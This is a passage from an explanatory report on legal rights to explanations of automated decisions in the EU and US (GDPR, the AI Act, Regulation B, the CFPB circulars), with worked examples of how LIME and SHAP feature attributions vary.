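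As an alternative, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The lender in the loan example could write that the applicant would have got her loan with an income of 35 instead of 30, a debt of 6 instead of 8, or one more year in her job. These counterfactual explanations benefit the lender because they reveal little about the model. They fit the Court's reasoning less well, because they are more obviously useful to someone who plans to apply again than to someone who thinks the refusal was wrong.

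The Vienna judges had also asked that the person be able to verify that the decision was really based on the information she received. They feared that any company could otherwise send false information, which would make the right worthless. The Court's answer was narrower. CK can check whether her personal data are correct, and the company must describe what it actually did, but the judgment gives her no way to test that description. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the account she received was so clumsy. If a company sends a believable false account, it breaks the law, but its customer may never find out.

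### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's defence had some support in Austrian law, which as a rule denied people access to their data if granting it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because the interests on both sides must be weighed case by case and a national legislature cannot fix the result in advance.

The company cannot weigh the competing interests either. If it believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. Under the preamble to the GDPR, the person should still receive some information.

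This procedure partly makes up for the fact that CK could not check the company's account. A judge or regulator who has the formula and the data can compare them with that account. But somebody has to bring a complaint first, and the authority must have the staff and expertise to examine a scoring model.

CK's case shows how long it can take to enforce the right to an explanation. She won a final ruling in 2019, and the Court of Justice answered questions about enforcing it only in 2025. The case then went back to Vienna, because the Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves national judges to decide the dispute. Few people would litigate for years over €10 a month. By 2025 an explanation could hardly have helped CK get the contract she had wanted, and most of the benefit will go to other people whom companies score.

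### Three rights compared

Two other EU laws now supplement the GDPR. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to an explanation, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act covers a much wider range of decisions. The three laws differ in when they apply, what they entitle people to, and who has to provide it.

| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
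|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Content | Meaningful information about the logic involved, its significance and the envisaged consequences | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
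| Who must explain | The controller, which can be a scoring agency | The lender | The deployer |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026 on the wording, but disputable |

For borrowers, the directive is easier to use than the GDPR. If a loan officer seriously reconsiders each score, the bank's decisions may fall outside Article 22, whereas the directive requires only that automated processing be involved. The duty to explain also falls on the lender, the company the borrower dealt with. A lender that bought its score will need the supplier's help to explain it. Górski warns that when several firms share responsibility for a model, each may not know how the others' parts work.

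The directive also requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, which may matter as much as the right to an explanation. A borrower who learns from an explanation that her address counted against her can then cite this rule to contest the decision, which makes the explanation much more useful. CK would probably not have benefited, because the directive's definition of credit excludes continuing services that customers pay for in instalments as they receive them.

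Article 86 of the AI Act covers systems for purposes such as hiring and managing workers, admitting students, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding on public benefits or asylum. It applies even if a person makes the final decision, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski therefore concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring.

The explanation required by Article 86 could turn out to be minimal. Suppose an employer's software ranks a job applicant fortieth and a manager reads only the top twenty applications. The employer might tell the applicant only this, without saying why she ranked fortieth, and claim to have explained the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Judges would probably want more if they read Article 86 in light of its purpose, as the Court of Justice read the GDPR.

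The directive is vague too. Górski points out that the "logic" of a credit assessment could mean anything from the fact that the lender used AI to a full set of equations. The directive's wording closely resembles the GDPR's, so the judgment in CK's case is likely to guide courts in interpreting it.

### Whether the AI Act's right already applies

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates. The rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems for hiring and credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems in products such as toys and medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. The EU says in the amendment's preamble that it delayed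 the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

The amendment's wording does not postpone Article 86. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the delay covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Provisions without their own date apply from 2 August 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for companies, describes that date the same way.

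Two other provisions nevertheless give deployers good arguments for resisting requests. Article 86 covers high-risk systems, but the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so that rule does not apply until December 2027. An employer could argue that no system of this kind is legally high-risk until then. A rejected applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list is already public.

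The other obstacle is harder for her to overcome. As Osborne Clarke's text shows, Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems that are on the market before the Chapter III date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. The AI Act's definition of "operators" includes deployers, so read literally, the article exempts them from everything in the Act except its bans on certain practices. Article 86 would then not bind them for any such system in use today. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The applicant's best reply is that the Act's preamble justifies the exemption by the need to spare providers from certifying existing products again, and explaining a decision to one rejected applicant requires no new certificate. That is a reasonable point about the exemption's purpose, but the wording is broader than that purpose. Someone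 rejected by hiring software in December 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86.

She may not even know that software was involved. The AI Act also requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This duty is in one of the postponed sections, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists it as having a grace period. So even on the reading most favourable to her, she would have a right to ask for an explanation well before anyone had to tell her that such a system had been used.

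The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would allow more automated decisions. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the proposed GDPR changes were still under negotiation in July 2026, so the Court's reading of Articles 15 and 22 continued to apply.

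### The Uber fine

A company can treat the GDPR's rule on automated decisions as a formality until a regulator enforces it. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) that the decision was made on 17 August and that the fine is the second-largest yet under the GDPR.

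According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority CNIL, the case began in France in 2020, when the human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers whose customer ratings were too low. The authority found that no human took part in these decisions, which cost the drivers their income from the platform.

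The European Data Protection Board published its summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, on 8 October 2026. It cites incidents from 2018 to 2022 and Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions, as well as Article 13, which governs what companies must tell people when they collect their data. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

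The summary does not cite Article 15(1)(h), so the fine does little to clarify what an individual explanation must contain. The authority could establish the main violation without explaining Uber's fraud model to anyone, because it only had to show that no human took part. This supports the view of Grote and Paulo, among others, that institutions can protect people from bad systems without requiring each person to understand them. But that protection is limited, since a driver whom Uber suspended in 2019 doesn't learn from the fine why the system suspected him and must claim any compensation separately.

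The drivers also needed help from an association and two national regulators, and it took six years to get this far. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data outside the EU.

### What lawyers make of the technical methods

A lender that wants to comply with the judgment in CK's case might start with the explanation tools its data scientists already use. State and colleagues studied whether legal experts would accept the explanations these tools produce. They collected nine valid questionnaires from academics and professionals who work on AI and law, and interviewed six legal professionals.

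In the study, an invented bank uses a model to give each customer a risk score and lends if the score is below 0.5. State and colleagues trained the model, a random forest, on credit data from southern Germany. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, which makes it hard to interpret. In the questionnaire, the experts played the bank's in-house legal adviser and assessed explanations meant for an ordinary customer.

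They saw the output of three tools. SHAP is a feature attribution method. DiCE produces several counterfactuals, which are slightly altered versions of the customer's data. LORE gives two rules, one that explains the decision and one that would have reversed it.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they contained too little information. Opinions on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any method satisfied the GDPR. The experts' judgments depended largely on whether an explanation would help the customer exercise her rights. The Court of Justice used much the same criterion in CK's case, but State and colleagues had designed their study before that ruling, when the AI Act was still a draft.

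The study's nine experts were chosen for their knowledge, so their views can't be generalised to all lawyers, and the study did not test customers. But if specialists in AI and law struggle with these explanations, most borrowers probably will too. The study also assumed favourable conditions, in which the bank offered its explanations voluntarily and did not manipulate them. State and colleagues point out that a real bank and its customer may have different interests. If several explanations were true, the bank could pick the one least likely to cause it trouble.

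Poor results like these may partly reflect how rarely developers test their explanation methods with users. State and colleagues cite a survey that found only about a fifth of explanation methods had been evaluated in user studies.

### Justification in place of explanation

Górski thinks better presentation will not solve the problem. In earlier studies by Górski and colleagues, a tool highlighted the passages of a text that most influenced a model's output. Lawyers, who were used to working with facts, evidence and arguments, were unsure what to make of the highlights. Górski argues that when a lender sends consumers this kind of output, the right to an explanation becomes a "regulatory fiction", because the lender has formally complied but the consumer cannot use what it sent.

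The alternative draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how somebody actually came to a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons they can give for it. Intuition or bias may influence a judge, but nobody asks for a record of the judge's brain activity. The parties get a written judgment that sets out the facts, the law and the argument that connects them. A judge who relies on an expert witness still has to give reasons, and Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a scoring agency.

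A lender following this advice would set out the relevant facts about the applicant, the legal and contractual rules, and the reasoning connecting them, in a form that a supervisory body could also examine. European data protection guidelines already advise companies to say which categories of data they use and why they consider them relevant.

The refused loan applicant would learn from a technical explanation that her debt took 0.8 off her score and that she fell short by 0.2. She might learn from a justification that the bank regards a debt of 8,000 on an income of 30,000 as a sign that she would struggle with further repayments. She can argue with that, for example by replying that most of the debt is a loan from her parents with no fixed repayments. Justification in Górski's sense is close to what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation. It also answers Taylor's complaint that a model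 has no reasons, because the people who run the bank would have to supply the reasons.

A justification can be persuasive yet misrepresent how the model reached its decision, like the invented letter about moving house. A judge's written reasons carry weight partly because a higher court can overturn the judgment if they are bad. A bank's letter places no similar constraint on its model. If the model marked the applicant down for her age, a well-argued letter about debt would hide what she most needed to know. Górski's example of a feature attribution, a statement that being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection, would be a poor justification but strong evidence of discrimination.

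Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, but admits that the models sometimes present false information as fact. As a safeguard, Górski proposes a layer of logical rules, written with expert knowledge of the scoring system, to cover the most common cases. The rules might catch many errors, but they would help least with unusual applicants, whom a statistical model is also more likely to misjudge.

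The judgment in CK's case, which Górski's paper does not discuss, weakens the proposal in two ways. First, the company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", which reasons put together afterwards without regard to the model would not do. Second, the Court has already held that a lender does not give a consumer an explanation by sending her only complex formulas, the practice Górski objects to most.

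Górski would still keep the technical tools, but have a human at the lender turn their output into something the consumer can act on. On this reading, the proposal adds a justification to the explanation rather than replacing it, which makes the proposal easier to defend. An applicant who has both can compare them. If the bank cites her debt but the model relied mainly on her address, the mismatch gives her a reason to ask for a review.

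## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to tell people why they refused them credit. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) to stop lenders discriminating against women. It later extended the ban to race, age and other grounds, and in 1976 it amended the Act to give refused applicants a right to reasons. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers.

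The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) lists the purposes that Congress and the courts have given for requiring lenders to explain credit refusals. A lender that knows it must explain its decisions is less likely to discriminate. An applicant who knows the reasons can improve her credit or get a mistake corrected. Congress also hoped for more competition between lenders.

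### What the letter contains

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refusal must normally be in writing. It must identify the lender and the federal agency that oversees it, and include a notice about the ban on discrimination. The lender must also either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can do all this orally.

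The reasons a lender gives must be specific and include the main ones. A lender can't just tell the applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The law therefore requires explanations to be faithful in the United States as well as in Europe.

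American lenders can be much briefer, however. They don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. According to the commentary, for example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The refused applicant in the loan example might learn that "length of employment" counted against her. She could guess that two years was too few, but not that three would have been enough. Other factors are harder to interpret. If a lender scored the age of her car and this was a reason for refusing her, it must tell her "age of automobile", even if she can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

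The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but it says, without citing evidence, that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The advice is sensible for a model with a dozen factors, since a long list would hide the ones that mattered most. With a model that uses hundreds of features, the top four may account for only a small part of the refusal, and the lender doesn't have to tell the applicant how much.

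The best-known sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* is a checklist of 23 reasons, including "Length of employment", "Limited credit experience" and "Bankruptcy", with a space for any other reason. A lender may not simply tick the closest box. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", because the form's "insufficient credit references" would be too broad.

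Even the three-feature loan formula fits the checklist badly. The debt box reads "Excessive obligations in relation to income", but the formula doesn't compare debt with income. The income box reads "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but the formula doesn't use the size of the loan. An applicant who saw the income box ticked might reasonably apply again for a smaller loan, and the lender would refuse her again because her score would be the same. To be accurate, the lender should write "income" and "amount of debt" in the space for other reasons.

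### Checking the data behind a refusal

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), helps applicants check the data. If the lender relied on a report from a credit bureau, it must name the bureau in its letter and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute any errors in it. As in Aisha's case, the loan applicant could find a mistake in her recorded debt this way without learning anything about the formula. But she would have to dispute it with the credit bureau and would probably need to apply for the loan again.

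If the lender used a credit score, the letter must also give the score, the range of possible scores, and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors explain the score, which may not be why the lender refused credit. For example, a late payment might have lowered someone's score the most, while the lender refused her because of her income. The commentary therefore states that listing the key factors does not satisfy the lender's separate duty under ECOA to give the reasons for the refusal.

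The FCRA also requires employers, landlords and insurers to send notices when they turn someone down because of a consumer report. But its protection depends on where the information came from. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), a borrower whom a lender refuses after looking at her rental history can see the report and dispute it if the record came from a credit bureau, but if it came from some other outside company, the sample form offers her only the right to ask in writing what kind of information it was. Colorado will go further from January 2027, when banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

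In the sample letters, the lender tells the applicant that the credit bureau "played no part in our decision" and can't explain it. In Europe, the credit bureau may have to give the explanation itself. The American rule is simpler for the applicant, who knows that the lender has to explain the decision. It is less helpful when the fault lies in how the credit bureau calculated the score, which the lender may not understand either.

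### How a score becomes a reason

A lender has to compare the applicant with others to find the principal reasons for a refusal. In the loan formula, debt can only lower a score, while income and years in a job can only raise it. If the lender looked only at the points, debt would be the reason for refusing everyone who had any. The sample letter for lenders that use credit scoring therefore introduces its list as the reasons the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants".

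Under the commentary, a lender can identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of people whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score". The lender can also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either approach.

Suppose that the average applicant has an income of 35, a debt of 3 and 4 years in the job, while the average person who just passed has an income of 45, a debt of 10 and 1 year in the job. The refused applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 8 and 2 years. Multiplying each figure by its weight in the formula gives these points:

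| | Refused applicant | All applicants | Difference | Applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Debt | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Years in job | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | 0.8 | 1.9 | −1.1 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Compared with all applicants, she fell furthest short on debt, then on years in the job, and only slightly short on income. Compared with people who just passed, she did better on debt and years in the job, so income is the only reason left for refusing her. The lender could lawfully give either debt or income as the reason in its letter to her, even though the model, her circumstances and the decision are the same in both cases.

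The choice affects what she does next. If the letter mentions only her income, she may not realise that paying off 2,000 of debt would have been enough. Her debt was already lower than that of the people who just passed, but reducing it would still have raised her score. The letter about income also gives her no reason to check whether the lender had the right figure for her debt, so she is less likely to catch a mistake.

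Which group is the better comparison depends on the purpose. The people who just passed are the natural comparison for someone who wants to know why she missed by 0.2, since the differences in that column add up to 0.2. The differences from all applicants add up to 1.1, far more than she needed to make up. In this example, however, the comparison with all applicants gives her more information she can use. A lender could tell her which group it used, but the rules on notices don't require it to.

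The commentary forbids lenders from leaving out a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, but the lender's choice of method determines which reasons count as principal. The averages used for comparison can also date from when the developer built the scoring system, so applicants may be compared with people who applied years earlier.

The reasons also depend on how finely the model divides up its data. Suppose the formula counted card debt, car loans and student loans separately, and the applicant's shortfall of 0.5 on debt consisted of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 on the three. Compared with all applicants, her biggest shortfall would now be the 0.4 for years in the job. A letter that listed the reasons in order would start with her job, even though her total shortfall on debt was unchanged. The FCRA requires key factors to appear in order of importance, but Regulation B's rules on notices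 don't require this of the principal reasons.

All of these calculations assume that each factor has its own points, as in a traditional scorecard. In a model where features interact, a lender first has to estimate how much each feature contributed, using methods such as Shapley values or LIME. These estimates may be wrong, and the lender still has the problem of choosing a comparison group.

### What a list of reasons leaves out

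Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined principal reasons and counterfactual explanations in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). Both kinds of explanation pick out a few features and leave out the rest. Barocas and colleagues argue that this is useful only if several easily overlooked assumptions hold.

One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who learns that her income was too low might find a new job that pays 40 instead of 30. The extra income adds 0.4 to her score, but starting the new job with no years of service subtracts 0.4. Her score is still 0.8, even though the letter gave her a true reason and she acted sensibly on it.

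Another assumption is that the data alone can show how different features compare. A lender can calculate that a debt of 2,000 is worth as many points as a year in a job, but not which is easier for a particular applicant to change. She may be able to wait a year but have no spare money, or have the money but be unable to wait. A list of reasons also treats the loan as separate from the rest of her life, when paying off a debt quickly could leave her unable to cover the rent.

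Barocas and colleagues also note that the advice implied by a list of reasons depends on the model staying the same, and on changes to a feature in one direction always having the same kind of effect. Such advice works best for yes-or-no decisions. Many lenders offer riskier borrowers a higher interest rate instead of refusing them, so someone who changes the feature named in her letter may get the loan but on terms she can't afford.

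A lender could choose more useful reasons if it knew more about each applicant. But it would then have to collect more personal information and judge what she could reasonably be expected to do, which is hard to reconcile with respecting her autonomy. If a standard method chooses the reasons instead, the lender still controls the choice because it picks the method. Regulation B thus gives American banks some lawful room to choose explanations that serve their own interests, which State and colleagues worried about.

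### Models that lenders cannot explain

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that ECOA does not permit lenders to make credit decisions with models so complex that the lenders cannot identify the reasons for a refusal. A lender's failure to understand its own technology is not a defense. On this reading, the duty to give reasons governs what a lender must write in its refusal letters and also limits which models it may use.

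The circular didn't ban complex models as such. In a footnote, the CFPB accepted that lenders might use post-hoc explanation methods, but noted that these only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation's accuracy, which may be impossible for some models. Unlike Rudin, the CFPB didn't call for abandoning these methods. It also didn't set a standard for how accurate an approximation had to be.

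There is some evidence that lenders can meet such a requirement. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, worked with researchers at Stanford to test explanation tools on lending models. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022) covers tools from seven companies and open-source tools. Some reliably identified features important to a model's refusals, even when the model was complex. No tool was best at every task, and the results depended on how well the tool suited the model and how carefully people used it.

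This is evidence that lenders can use a complex model and still send an accurate letter. But a lender can't assume its own tool works just because others have done well in tests. The tests also evaluated only the tools, so they don't show whether borrowers who receive four correctly chosen reasons understand them or do anything differently.

The following year, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed lenders that ticked boxes on the sample checklist when their real reasons were not on it. It gives the example of a model that rejects an applicant because of her profession. The lender might see this as a matter of future earnings, but "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. She could waste a lot of effort documenting her income when the model had rejected her for being, say, a musician.

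Lenders also have to be specific when they use data about people's behaviour. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought. The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the credit card company CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit after they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. Few people would guess that from a letter about purchasing history, but customers who knew could pay in cash, switch to another card or complain.

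The CFPB argued that specific reasons matter even more because lenders don't have to explain how a factor relates to repayment. This is a good argument, but requiring lenders to explain the connection would be a more complete solution. That would mean changing the commentary, which a circular can't do.

### The withdrawal of the circulars

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. Its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives general reasons and does not specifically criticize either circular. The bureau now wanted to issue guidance only when it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and it was cutting back enforcement. It also said that much of the guidance had departed from the law, and that the withdrawal might not be final.

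The Regulatory Review's *What Does the CFPB’s Mass Guidance Withdrawal Mean?* (2025), an opinion piece critical of the bureau, predicted that withdrawing the documents would have little legal effect. For credit notices, this seems broadly right. The circulars interpreted existing duties, and the 2023 one stated that it imposed no legal requirements on lenders. The remaining rules have no exception for AI. Regulation B requires specific and accurate reasons, its commentary covers surprising factors such as the age of a car, and its appendix forbids ticking the closest box.

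Lenders and applicants lost a clear official statement that lenders may not use a model if they can't give accurate reasons for its refusals. A lender could now argue that it did its best with an imperfect tool. A court might well reject that argument, since a letter with the wrong reasons is still inaccurate, but someone would have to bring a case first.

The bureau's decision to enforce less may matter more than the missing guidance. It announced that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, and would not prioritise action against companies that ignored the withdrawn documents. Other federal regulators and state attorneys general can still act, and applicants can sue. But an applicant is no more likely than CK to recognise that a believable reason is false. Someone with access to the model has to check the letters, and the CFPB was the agency best placed to do so.

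### What changed in 2026

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published amendments to Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July. The amendments did not change the rules on notices, so lenders must still give the principal reasons for refusing credit, in the same form and by the same deadline. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the consumer advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, lists these rules among the parts that remain unchanged.

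The amendments narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The change that matters most to people refused credit is the removal of the "effects test". *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that the test let applicants challenge a rule that looked neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage, unless the rule met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not allow such claims. Neutral criteria are prohibited only if the lender designed or applied them as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people on that basis.

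This makes the same letter less useful. Suppose a lender refuses a woman credit because of "length of employment", and she has spent fewer years in her job because she took time off to raise children. Under the old rule, she or a group acting for women like her could have argued that the factor disadvantaged women more than the lender's business justified. Under the new rule, she has to show that the lender intended to disadvantage women. Her letter can't show that, because a lender doesn't have to explain why it uses a factor.

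The Federal Reserve, like consumer groups, has raised concerns about such factors. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported its warning that rent and employment records could serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. A letter naming one of these records would tell an applicant what counted against her, but she would have fewer ways to challenge the record's use than a year earlier.

NCLC points out that the federal Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on effects for mortgages and other home loans, and that several states have strong laws, which may cover car loans and credit cards too. Courts could also reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington, D.C., to have the amendments struck down. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of community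 development organisations filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October.

In a separate rule in May 2026, the CFPB dropped lenders' reasons for refusal and pricing information from the data it collects on small-business loans. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the change was meant to reduce the burden on lenders, who would have had to report this information under an earlier version of the rules. Small businesses can still obtain the reasons for their own refusals, but an owner can't tell from a single letter whether a lender gives the same reason unusually often to a particular group. The dropped data could have helped regulators detect such patterns.

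## How reliable feature attributions are

LIME and SHAP are the two best-known tools for estimating how much each feature contributed to a decision. They can give different numbers for the same decision.

A second invented loan model shows why. Its only inputs are whether an applicant has high debt and whether she is new in her job. Someone with neither scores 1.5. High debt alone lowers the score by 0.1 and a new job alone lowers it by 0.2, but the two together lower it by 0.9. The applicant has both, so she scores 0.6, below the pass mark of 1.0. The separate effects of her debt and her job account for 0.3 of the 0.9 she lost, and their combination accounts for the other 0.6. Nothing in the model determines how to divide this last 0.6 between her debt and her job.

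### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME relies on the idea that even a complicated model may behave simply near a single case, much as a winding road looks straight over a few metres.

LIME explains a model's decision using only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes up many cases by randomly altering the applicant's features, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to these cases, making those more like the applicant count more, and usually limits how many features the formula can use. The explanation consists of the weights the formula gives to those features.

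A common choice for the weight of a case is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the applicant and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The user chooses σ, and the choice changes the attributions. For example, the two-feature model has only four possible applicants. If changing one feature cuts a case's weight to a quarter and changing both cuts it to a sixteenth, the best-fitting formula subtracts 0.58 for high debt and 0.68 for a new job. If all four cases count equally, it subtracts 0.40 and 0.50.

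As the neighbourhood narrows further, the figures approach 0.7 and 0.8, the amounts by which the applicant's score would rise if she changed one thing and left the other alone. She would score 1.3 without the debt and 1.4 with long service.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by applying it to models simple enough to inspect, which used at most ten words to classify any product review. On average, LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is encouraging, but nobody can run the same check on the complicated models that most need explaining. Ribeiro and colleagues also accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is far from linear even close to the case being explained.

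### Shapley values

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a formula from game theory for dividing a shared cost among the people who ran it up. Here the features take the place of the people, and the model's output takes the place of the cost. The method adds the features one at a time, notes how much each one changes the output, and averages the changes over every possible order. In symbols, the Shapley value of feature i is

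φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are n features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have a reference person's values. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Two features can come in only two orders, so each order counts for half. The reference is someone with low debt and long service, who scores 1.5. If the applicant's debt comes first, it lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.4, a drop of 0.1. If it comes second, it lowers the score from 1.3 to 0.6, a drop of 0.7. The average drop is 0.4, so the Shapley value of her debt is −0.4. Her new job lowers the score by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.5. Each feature gets its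 separate effect plus half of the joint effect, and together they account for the full drop of 0.9.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. The attributions and the reference output add up to the model's output. Absent features get zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. This result makes an equal split of the joint effect a principled convention, but it can't show that the debt was responsible for 0.4 of the refusal, because the model doesn't determine each feature's share of a joint effect.

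For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An American lender makes the same calculation when it compares an applicant's points with the average points of all applicants, and it also has to choose a comparison group.

### The choice of reference

Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who has high debt and long service and scores 1.4. The applicant differs from this person only in her job, so the attribution is −0.8 for her job and zero for her debt. The table shows how much the attributions change even though the model and the applicant stay the same.

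| Method | High debt | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with low debt and long service | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Shapley values, compared with high debt and long service | 0 | −0.80 |
| Shapley values, compared with low debt and a new job | −0.70 | 0 |
| LIME, all four cases equal | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| LIME, nearby cases count more | −0.58 | −0.68 |

In the second row, the attribution of zero to debt could badly mislead her, because clearing her debt would raise her score to 1.3 and get her the loan.

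In practice, tools usually compare the applicant with a whole set of people and average the results. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several ways of doing this and argues that the variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless. One way is to average only over people who match the applicant on the features added so far. This accounts for correlations between features, but it can give credit to features that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but Shapley values calculated this way still credited the unused features. After a tiny amount of noise was added to the data, so that no two patients matched exactly, all ten features received identical attributions.

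*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives another example, in which a feature the model doesn't use gets as much credit as one it does, because the two are correlated. A lender that relied on this version might tell an applicant that her address counted against her when its model never used addresses, which would break the American rule on accurate reasons.

A reader can also misunderstand an attribution that accurately reflects the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that LIME and SHAP give importance to features with no statistical link to the outcome, which a model may use only to correct other features. For example, a lender's model might use local prices to judge how much an applicant's income will buy, even if people in expensive areas repay as reliably as anyone else. Someone who saw "local prices" in an explanation could wrongly conclude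 that the lender considers people in those areas more likely to default.

### When methods disagree

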